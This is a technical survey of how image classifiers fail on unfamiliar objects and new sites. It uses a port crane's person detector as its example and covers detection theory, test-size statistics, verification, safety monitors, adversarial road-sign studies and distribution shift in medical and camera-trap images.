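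Digital images technically meet this condition, because each pixel has a limited number of values. But Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, calculate that there are more than $10^{6{,}000{,}000}$ possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. For a single familiar class, Fang and colleagues show that the detector must be able to represent almost every way of dividing the possible images into familiar and unfamiliar. No real detector could do this for so many images, so the positive result has little practical value.

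The answer is more useful when the familiar images come from a limited number of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error both on the familiar images and on whatever unfamiliar images turn up. To judge whether this holds for the crane, the developer would need some idea of what could end up on the quay.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of training images needed may vary from one case to another. Under this definition, a fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is sufficient, though the mere absence of overlap is still not. Suppose every unfamiliar image differs from every familiar one by more than some distance $\tau$. A detector that accepts a new image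 only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training image will never accept an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

The crane probably does not meet this condition at the pixel level, because a small gas cylinder on a wide quay may change the picture less than a passing cloud does. Even with a gap, the number of training images needed to cover the familiar region can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. The gap may be clearer in the features a trained network computes from the image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of the data may explain why practical detectors work reasonably well on benchmarks.

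### Moving a classifier to another quay

A classifier can also get worse when every object is familiar, for example when the port installs the same network on a crane at a second quay. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse. Their theorem is for two labels, such as *person* and *no person*. If $S$ is the source, where the training images come from, and $T$ is the target, where the classifier $h$ will work, then

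$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate on the new quay. The first term on the right is the error rate on the old quay, which the developer can estimate from labelled test images.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much images from the old and new quays differ in ways that can affect a given family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the images from each quay. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers in the family.

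The developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a network to tell which quay a picture comes from. The network's error rate gives a simpler divergence, which is normally no larger than the one in the formula. If the best network misclassifies 45% of the pictures from each quay, this divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the bound. If it misclassifies only 5%, the divergence is 1.8, which adds 0.9. The crane's classifier could then be wrong about nearly every picture without exceeding the bound. The bound may be far too pessimistic, since a network could tell the quays apart by the buildings in the background even if the dock workers look the same.

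The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two quays that any single classifier in the family could achieve. Suppose the first quay's rules count a driver inside a cab as part of the vehicle, and the second quay's count him as a person. If 10% of the frames on each quay show only such a driver, and these frames look alike, a single classifier must get each of them wrong on one quay or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.10. The developer cannot discover this conflict from unlabelled pictures of the second quay, because the pictures would be the same under either rule.

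Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that without labels for the new images, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed just because the divergence is small, even if any given image would have the same label in both places. In their example, the images are points on a line, and a classifier can only choose a cut-off. The old points lie at odd positions and are all labelled 0, while the new points lie at the even positions between them and are all labelled 1. The divergence is small because the points are so closely interleaved, yet the best classifier for the old points gets almost every new point wrong. The existence of a good joint classifier is not sufficient by itself either. Giving more weight to the old images that resemble the new ones can reduce the error in one case and greatly increase it in another that looks identical to the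 developer.

For large networks, the bound has a further problem. A developer who estimates the divergence from $m$ pictures of each quay must add a term for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, and $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. If $D$ were one million and the developer had a million pictures from each quay, this term would be about 21, though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than 80 billion pictures from each quay.

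The formula is still useful for showing what the developer needs to know. It also gives the developer a good reason to label some images from the second quay and measure the error there directly.

### How many test images are enough

Suppose the developer tests the network on $n$ images from the second quay and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

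$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule when they report operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

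A thousand test images without an error show only that the classifier's error rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes about three million images without an error, or about 4.7 million if there is one error.

Safety standards often set their limits per hour. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the limit for equipment in continuous use at safety integrity level 2 is one failure in a million hours. By the same rule, one crane would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this limit.

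At ten frames a second, a video camera on the crane records three million images in less than four days, but neighbouring frames are near copies, not independent trials. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume for cars that frames less than one metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. If the crane travels at one metre per second and the developer keeps one frame every ten metres, collecting three million frames takes 347 days of non-stop travel. Even these frames would not be fully independent, because the crane keeps passing the same containers.

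The numbers are much larger for automated driving, where Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their inputs are guesses, and a single label per image costs less than the detailed labels they assume, but the test would still be impractical at a hundredth of the cost.

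Redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed if the components fail independently. Suppose the crane stops whenever either of two networks reports a person. If each misses one person in a thousand and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. Each network then needs to classify only about 3,700 images of people without error, after an adjustment for testing two networks. But in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments on simple image datasets, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. With that correlation, the probability of a joint miss is 0.001² + 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about one person in 1,700, which is hardly better than one network alone. Using images from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough for the full reduction in test data.

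The 3/n rule also assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will record. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most datasets fail this condition because their makers choose a list of classes and then collect whatever images are convenient for each. Adding more images does not remove the resulting bias. They conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, though they allow an exception for all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. Their conclusion is also too strong for a crane on a fixed quay, where the developer can record a whole year of operation and draw test images from it at random. The result would then apply to that quay for as long as conditions there stay the same.

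### Proofs about a single image

Formal verification means treating the network as a mathematical function and trying to prove that the label it gives an image stays the same under every change up to a set size, rather than testing only a sample of changes.

Consider a toy network with one pixel $x$, whose score for *person* exceeds its score for *empty* by

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x-1) + \text{ReLU}(1-x) - 0.45$$

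The developer wants to prove that $g$ is positive for every $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Over this range, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Using the two minimum values in $g$ gives a lower bound of −0.05, which does not prove that $g$ is positive. The bound is too low because the two minimum values occur at different brightnesses.

A verifier can solve this by splitting the range at 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on. Below 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and the second is at least 0.5, so $g$ is at least 0.05. Above 0.5, the two add up to $x$, so $g$ is again at least 0.05. The label is therefore *person* over the whole range. In a large network, many ReLUs may switch on or off within the permitted range, and each can double the number of cases, so fifty could produce about $10^{15}$. Verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most cases without examining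 them individually, but they can still run out of time.

In 2018 Hein and colleagues wrote that methods of this kind gave reasonable guarantees only for small networks. Developers of verification tools now hold an annual competition to compare their tools. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared the tools by scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Network size is therefore still a central difficulty, even though each proof concerns only a small neighbourhood of one input.

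Randomised smoothing works with larger networks because it does not examine their internal calculations. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and one label wins with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. No change to the image smaller than

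$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then overturn that label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to a single run of the original network. It also has a small probability of being wrong, because the developer has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of noisy copies.

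With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. This allows a large change to one pixel but very little change to the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If all of them brighten equally, the guarantee covers a change of at most about 0.0008 in each, or about a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The change in brightness when a cloud moves away from the sun is far larger.

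Classifying all the noisy copies also takes time, which matters on a crane that has to process ten frames a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times as fast. Its tests include ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the method certified the correct label for 81.0% of the test images against changes whose absolute values add up to 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A total change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture is only a quarter of a brightness step per value. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the network around each image, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

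### From one image to a working site

A proof that a label is stable does not show that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture *empty* passes any stability check, but a crane relying on it would never stop for a person. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore measure stability only with respect to the true label. They then try to combine many local results to estimate the probability that the classifier will mislabel its next input.

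They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur in use:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_i w_i\, e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate in cell $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of inputs that fall there. This connects local test results with how often inputs from each cell occur, which a certificate for one image does not account for. In the demonstration, each input has only two numbers, and a 250 by 250 grid gives 62,500 cells. Ten pixels at the same resolution would give about $10^{24}$ cells.

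The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent, that the recorded data represent actual use and that every small cell has a single true label. The third assumption has some support, since pictures with different labels in the image datasets that Zhao and colleagues cite are much further apart than the distances stability tests usually cover. The first two are harder to defend on a quay, because consecutive frames show the same worker and the weather changes with the seasons.

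Most cells contain no recorded image, so they have no label. Zhao and colleagues label each of these cells by a majority vote of the network's own predictions within it, assuming that the network does better there than random guessing. If the training images are all from summer, an image of a dock worker in a wet raincoat falls in one of these cells. If the network labelled him *empty* throughout that cell, the method would record *empty* as the true label and count no errors.

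## Experiments with objects and inputs missing from the training data

To find out how a classifier handles unfamiliar objects, researchers usually remove every picture of one class, such as animals, from the training set and train the network on the rest. They then test it on a mixture of animals and familiar classes. None of the network's labels is correct for an animal, so it should reject those pictures.

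Many experiments skip the retraining and take the unfamiliar pictures from another dataset. Researchers call these pictures "near" if they resemble the familiar classes and "far" if they do not. For a network trained on cats and trucks, dogs are near and handwritten digits are far.

A detector gives each picture a familiarity score, and the system rejects any picture that scores below a threshold. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose four ordinary frames from the crane score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two frames with a gas cylinder score 0.90 and 0.50. The ordinary frame scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

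AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector on a working crane has to use a single one. Researchers therefore also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. That threshold still rejects 5% of familiar frames, which at ten frames a second means an average of 30 false rejections a minute.

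### Softmax scores and distances

The simplest detector uses the highest softmax score as the familiarity score. It needs no extra training, but softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, as the gas cylinder example showed. Some detectors keep this information by using the highest raw score instead, or an "energy" that combines all the raw scores.

Another family of detectors measures distance. Just before the raw scores, the network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features. The developer records the features of all the training pictures, computes the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and estimates how widely the features spread around these averages. For a new picture with features $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

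$$d^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, describes the spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 4 in a feature with a standard deviation of 4 adds 1 to the total. The same difference in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 16. The system rejects pictures that are too far from every class.

### Repeated runs and the Z-test

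*Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing* (Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen, 2021) proposed a reject option that runs the network several times on each picture. It used a probabilistic version of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Each run draws new weights from distributions learned in training, so the scores vary slightly between runs.

After $n$ runs, the system computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each label's score. It takes the label with the highest mean and compares it with every other label using a Z-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ:

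$$Z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n+\sigma_2^2/n}}$$

The system returns the top label if every Z-score exceeds a chosen threshold, and otherwise rejects the picture. Suppose *person* averages 0.55 and *empty* 0.40 over 25 runs, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then Z is 0.15/0.057, or about 2.7, which passes a threshold of 2 but not one of 3.

They tested the method on two datasets. They cut individual objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, sorted them into humans, vehicles, animals and background, and trained on 260,000 pictures without the animals. They also withheld cars and trucks from CIFAR and trained on the other eight classes. They compared the method with a threshold on the ordinary softmax score, which earlier researchers had found to work better than another method based on repeated runs.

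| Withheld classes | Z-test, partial area | Softmax, partial area |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (COCO) | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Cars and trucks (CIFAR) | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Bakhshi Germi and colleagues calculated what they label AUROC from only the part of each curve where the method still gave valid answers. These are therefore not ordinary AUROC values, and 0.29 does not mean that softmax did worse than guessing. Softmax scores cannot exceed 1, and many unfamiliar pictures score so close to 1 that no usable threshold rejects them. If the strictest usable threshold still accepts 60% of unfamiliar pictures, the curve covers only the remaining 40% of the horizontal axis, so its area cannot exceed 0.4, however well the scores rank the pictures.

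For comparison, *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports ordinary AUROC values on a CIFAR benchmark of 0.92 for both softmax and Mahalanobis distance, and 0.93 for energy. These values are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images and come from a different network, so they do not show what the Z-test would score on the same scale.

The partial area is a useful measure, since a safety application may need a false acceptance rate too low for softmax to reach. But raw scores have no upper limit either, and Bakhshi Germi and colleagues did not compare their method with detectors that use raw scores. They left out other leading methods because these required a particular network structure or had been tested only on simpler datasets.

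Another weakness of the test is that Z grows with the square root of the number of runs. With the same means and spreads, 100 runs would raise Z from 2.7 to 5.3, even though the object would be no more familiar to the classifier. The test can detect uncertainty between labels, but it misses consistent mistakes. If the gas cylinder scores about 0.90 for *empty* and 0.05 for each other label in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.02, Z is about 150 after 25 runs and the system accepts the wrong answer.

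### Results on shared benchmarks

OpenOOD is an open-source framework for comparing detectors on the same networks and datasets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports OpenOOD results for a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. The detector compares each picture with text for the familiar classes and "negative" text for other things.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC | FPR95 |
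|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, other objects (near) | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, other small pictures (near) | 0.92 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, handwritten digits (far) | 1.00 | 0% |

The perfect result on handwritten digits is of little use to a port, where unfamiliar objects are more likely to resemble familiar ones. On NINCO, the detector accepts about six in ten unfamiliar objects at the standard setting. Progress on images that resemble the training data can also be slow. *RankOOD* (2025) set a new best result on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, by raising AUROC half a percentage point.

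No detector performs best in every setting. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and its own method does not perform best on every test set. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examines how training affects detection by running 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Detection tended to improve with network accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and became slightly worse as accuracy rose further.

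Some modern training methods, such as blending two pictures into one, partly explain the decline because they compress the features and bring those of familiar and unfamiliar pictures closer together. The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others, so a developer who retrains the crane's network to improve its accuracy needs to test the detector again.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

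Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring rules will not solve out-of-distribution detection. A softmax detector measures whether the network is unsure which familiar label to choose, and a distance detector measures whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution from the training data.

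In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two classes overlapped in the network's feature space. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Uncertainty can also make a familiar image seem unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network has good reason to be uncertain about the label. When Li and colleagues tested how well softmax-type detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

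To estimate how well any detector could do with a network's features, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Even with the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult near dataset was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle was linear and a more flexible one might separate more of the pictures. The gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors is better evidence for their argument. Much of that gap closed when they chose which combinations of features the distance detector used, but the best choice for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kinds of unfamiliar objects will appear.

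Adding an *unknown* label has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of *unknown*. It then labelled bottles and cans as *unknown*, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

Some apparent failures come from badly built tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The training data had included memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. When he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Such leaks explain few of the failures elsewhere, however. His check for them flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, and he attributes that result to the pair's difficulty rather than a leak. Even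 in his clean tests, a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class did better than detectors without them, which supports Li and colleagues.

Another response is to change the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that a network trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans, discards the information that identifies that kind. It proposes first filtering images in a different feature space that keeps this information. This should help a scan classifier reject a holiday photograph, but it helps less with an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise normal scan.

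*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a detector by how well it catches wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, since not all unfamiliar inputs are dangerous and not all familiar ones are safe. This goal suits the crane better, because a dock worker whom the network labels *empty* is in danger even if he looks exactly like the training pictures. Detectors still fall short by this measure, though, because a confident wrong answer about a gas cylinder is hard to catch.

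### Ensembles and shared mistakes

The ensembles that Bakhshi Germi proposes for an incomplete dataset rely on disagreement between networks. To measure it, the system subtracts the average uncertainty within each network from the uncertainty of their averaged scores. With $M$ networks, scores $p_m$, average scores $\bar p$ and entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, the disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

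Suppose there are two labels and two networks. If one network gives *person* 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.37. If both give it 0.5, the average is the same but $D$ is zero, because the networks make the same uncertain prediction. If both give *empty* 0.9 for a gas cylinder, $D$ is again zero, and the ensemble gives no warning.

How often this happens depends on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a discouraging correlation of nearly 0.6, but they used simple image datasets, so the figure may not apply to gas cylinders.

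Li and colleagues add the theoretical objection that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which weights are right, which shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of familiar objects, this uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. In their experiment, a probabilistic last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as they added training data, until it did about as well as an ordinary network. They varied only that layer, so an ensemble of different architectures might keep more of its disagreement. The objection applies more directly to the Z-test, which also relies on a distribution over weights.

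An ensemble may still be useful for its accuracy on familiar objects. To find out whether it also helps with classes missing from the training data, developers need to test it separately on objects that were withheld from training and resemble those expected on the site.

### What rejections cost

A reject option can make a classifier look much safer than it makes the machine. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, count correct and wrong answers separately among the accepted and rejected pictures. Suppose the crane's network classifies 1,000 frames, 950 of them correctly, and the reject option withholds 130 answers:

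| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 860 | 10 |
| Rejected | 90 | 40 |

The system rejects four-fifths of the errors, which lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 1.1%. But it also rejects 90 correct answers, which make up more than two-thirds of its rejections.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures of this trade-off in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. If every error counts equally, the values here are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09. Guerin and colleagues note that most evaluations of classifiers make this assumption, usually without stating it.

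The assumption is wrong for the crane. If the crane stops for people, vehicles and rejected frames alike, rejecting a frame labelled *person* changes nothing. Only rejections of frames labelled *empty* can prevent an accident or cause an unnecessary stop. If all 40 errors that the monitor caught were empty scenes labelled *person*, the monitor would not improve safety.

The value of a rejection also depends on what the machine can do next. Zoppi and colleagues point out that a train can enter a safe state when a component stops producing output, but an aircraft cannot simply stop.

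A runtime safety monitor detects dangerous errors and reacts to them. It can check the network's input, features or output, or use a separate sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. This monitor would react to a gas cylinder without needing a label for it. They consider stopping for every object too conservative for a car, but it may be acceptable for a crane whose path should be clear.

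### Altered road signs

Some inputs missing from the training data are designed to cause an error. An attacker can keep the network's weights fixed and look for a change to a picture that increases the loss, which training reduces by changing the weights. Many changes, each too slight for a person to notice, can together produce a different label. Attackers do not always need access to the network, because an input designed for one network sometimes misleads another.

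An attack on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack that used altered signs under real driving conditions, and claims it was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how far such results carry over to other cars. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, and tried them on four car models from popular brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and succeeded in all three runs in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their attacks on unfamiliar academic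 networks.

With only three runs per combination, zero successes do not show that a car is immune, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The tests also took place on sunny afternoons at five miles an hour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after it had disappeared, and cleared it only once they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could recognise it. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten independent opportunities hides the sign on only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because one false recognition is enough. If the car has a 10% chance of recognising the fake sign at each of ten independent opportunities, it registers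 the sign on 65% of approaches.

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because both successful attacks were on the same car, which had this memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack.

### Missing data or brittleness

Bakhshi Germi groups adversarial inputs with unfamiliar classes under incomplete data, while Abrecht and colleagues put adversarial inputs under brittleness. One way to decide is to ask whether more ordinary pictures would solve the problem. With enough pictures of gas cylinders and a label for them, the crane's network could learn to recognise them. The training set may already contain thousands of correctly labelled stop signs, but an attacker designs a misleading sticker around whatever the network has learned from them. Brittleness is therefore the better category for most attacks, and Ferreira and colleagues also list attacks separately from new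 classes.

The best argument for Bakhshi Germi's choice is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures with their correct labels to the training set. This can make a network harder to mislead. However, Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often produce adversarial inputs with far less computation than defenders need, and that common measures of robustness poorly predict how a network performs under attack.

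Adversarial training can also make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. In the experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, most of the networks below the standard accuracy had been trained this way, and detection tended to worsen as their accuracy fell. A developer who treats adversarial attacks and new classes as one problem could miss this conflict.

The boundary between an unfamiliar object and a slightly altered familiar one is less clear when an attacker covers a whole sign with a poster. If the result no longer looks like any real sign, a detector might reject it as unfamiliar. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors as well, so a good result on withheld classes is not evidence that a detector will catch an attack.

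## Experiments with images from a new place, time or camera

Suppose the port sells its crane to another port. The camera there still films people, vehicles and empty ground, and the images are sharp and well lit. But the classifier may do worse, because the images no longer come from the same source as its training set. This is the second concern on Bakhshi Germi's list, an inadequate dataset.

The move can change three things. The dockers may wear orange overalls instead of yellow jackets, which changes what appears in the pictures. People may walk past the crane more often, which changes how often each label is correct. The new owner may also fit another camera, which records the same scene in different colours. The joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$ separates some of these changes:

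$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Frequency affects $p(y)$, while the overalls and the camera both affect $p(x \mid y)$.

A change in how often a class appears can make a classifier's scores misleading even if everything looks the same. Suppose people appear in 1% of frames at the old port and 10% at the new one, and a certain image would have a 20% probability of showing a person at the old port. The overall odds of a person are 11 times as high at the new port, so the odds for this image rise from 0.25 to 2.75, and the probability rises to 73%. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct the scores this way without retraining, but no such formula exists for changes in appearance, such as orange overalls.

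### How to measure the loss

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing classifiers on data from new sources. One contains pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Its test pictures come from different cameras than its training pictures. Another contains microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous.

The difference between a network's accuracy at old sites and at new ones can reflect more than the change of site, because the new images may be harder for any network. *WILDS* gives the example of wheat, which some regions plant more densely, making individual heads harder to detect even for a network trained there. A better comparison tests two networks on the same images from the new site, one trained on images from the old site and the other on images from the new one. Suppose the crane's network scores 98% at the old port and 90%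 at the new one, but a network trained at the new port scores only 93% there because the quay is more cluttered. The change of source then accounts for three points of the eight-point drop. Developers often cannot make this comparison because it requires many labelled images from the new site.

WILDS includes datasets with large drops in performance and leaves out others where the drop was small. It therefore shows that a change of source can seriously reduce performance, but not how often this happens. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023), accuracy on the camera-trap images did not fall at new sites, possibly because the dataset covers 323 sites and the network had already learned from many backgrounds.

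Other camera-trap results are much worse. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a study that trained six networks on 47,279 pictures from Parks Canada. The best network was right 95.6% of the time at the training sites and 68.7% at new ones, so its error rate rose about sevenfold. Because a fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with deer. A network trained on images from a crane that works a single quay can learn to rely on the background in the same way.

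### Hospitals and scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how often they see each disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, drew 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and tested networks on images from hospitals outside their training sets, finding that performance varied. This test resembles what happens when a hospital buys a finished product, but patients and equipment change together, so the results do not show which one caused a drop in performance.

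A classifier can also learn to recognise the source of an image instead of the disease. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* took its COVID-19 X-rays from one database and its normal ones from another. When it replaced the normal X-rays with some from a third database, one network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but almost none of the normal images, giving an accuracy of 48%. The network had probably learned what the original normal database looked like and treated everything else as COVID-19.

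*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used breast cancer samples from 200 cases and four scanners to isolate the effect of equipment. The task was to detect dividing cells rather than to classify images. The F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were correct, averaged 0.683 when networks were trained and tested on images from the same scanner, and 0.325 when they were trained on one scanner and tested on another.

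The size of this effect depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that performance fell in 11 of 14 cases. The drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT, perhaps because CT images depend less on the settings that vary between scanners.

### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on a broad collection of images. Because those images come from many places and cameras, images from a new place or camera should differ less from the training data.

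Accuracy on camera-trap images varies greatly by site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps. They gave it a list of the species expected at each site but no further training. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. The model's average confidence at a site was a poor predictor of its accuracy there, since many sites departed from the general trend.

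Pathology laboratories each cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, the hospital a sample came from can be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier built on such features confidently labelled a malignant sample normal because it associated the hospital with healthy tissue.

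A model that recognises the hospital is dangerous when its training set contains mostly healthy tissue from one hospital and mostly tumours from another, because it can then use the hospital to predict the label. This is harmless if each hospital supplies the same mix of diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced wrong cancer labels to images of other cancers from the same centre.

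Larger training sets help to some extent. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study in which Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the size of a model's training set and its robustness. Larger training sets also tend to be more varied, so the correlation does not show that more images from the same few hospitals would help. Correcting the colours or features reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

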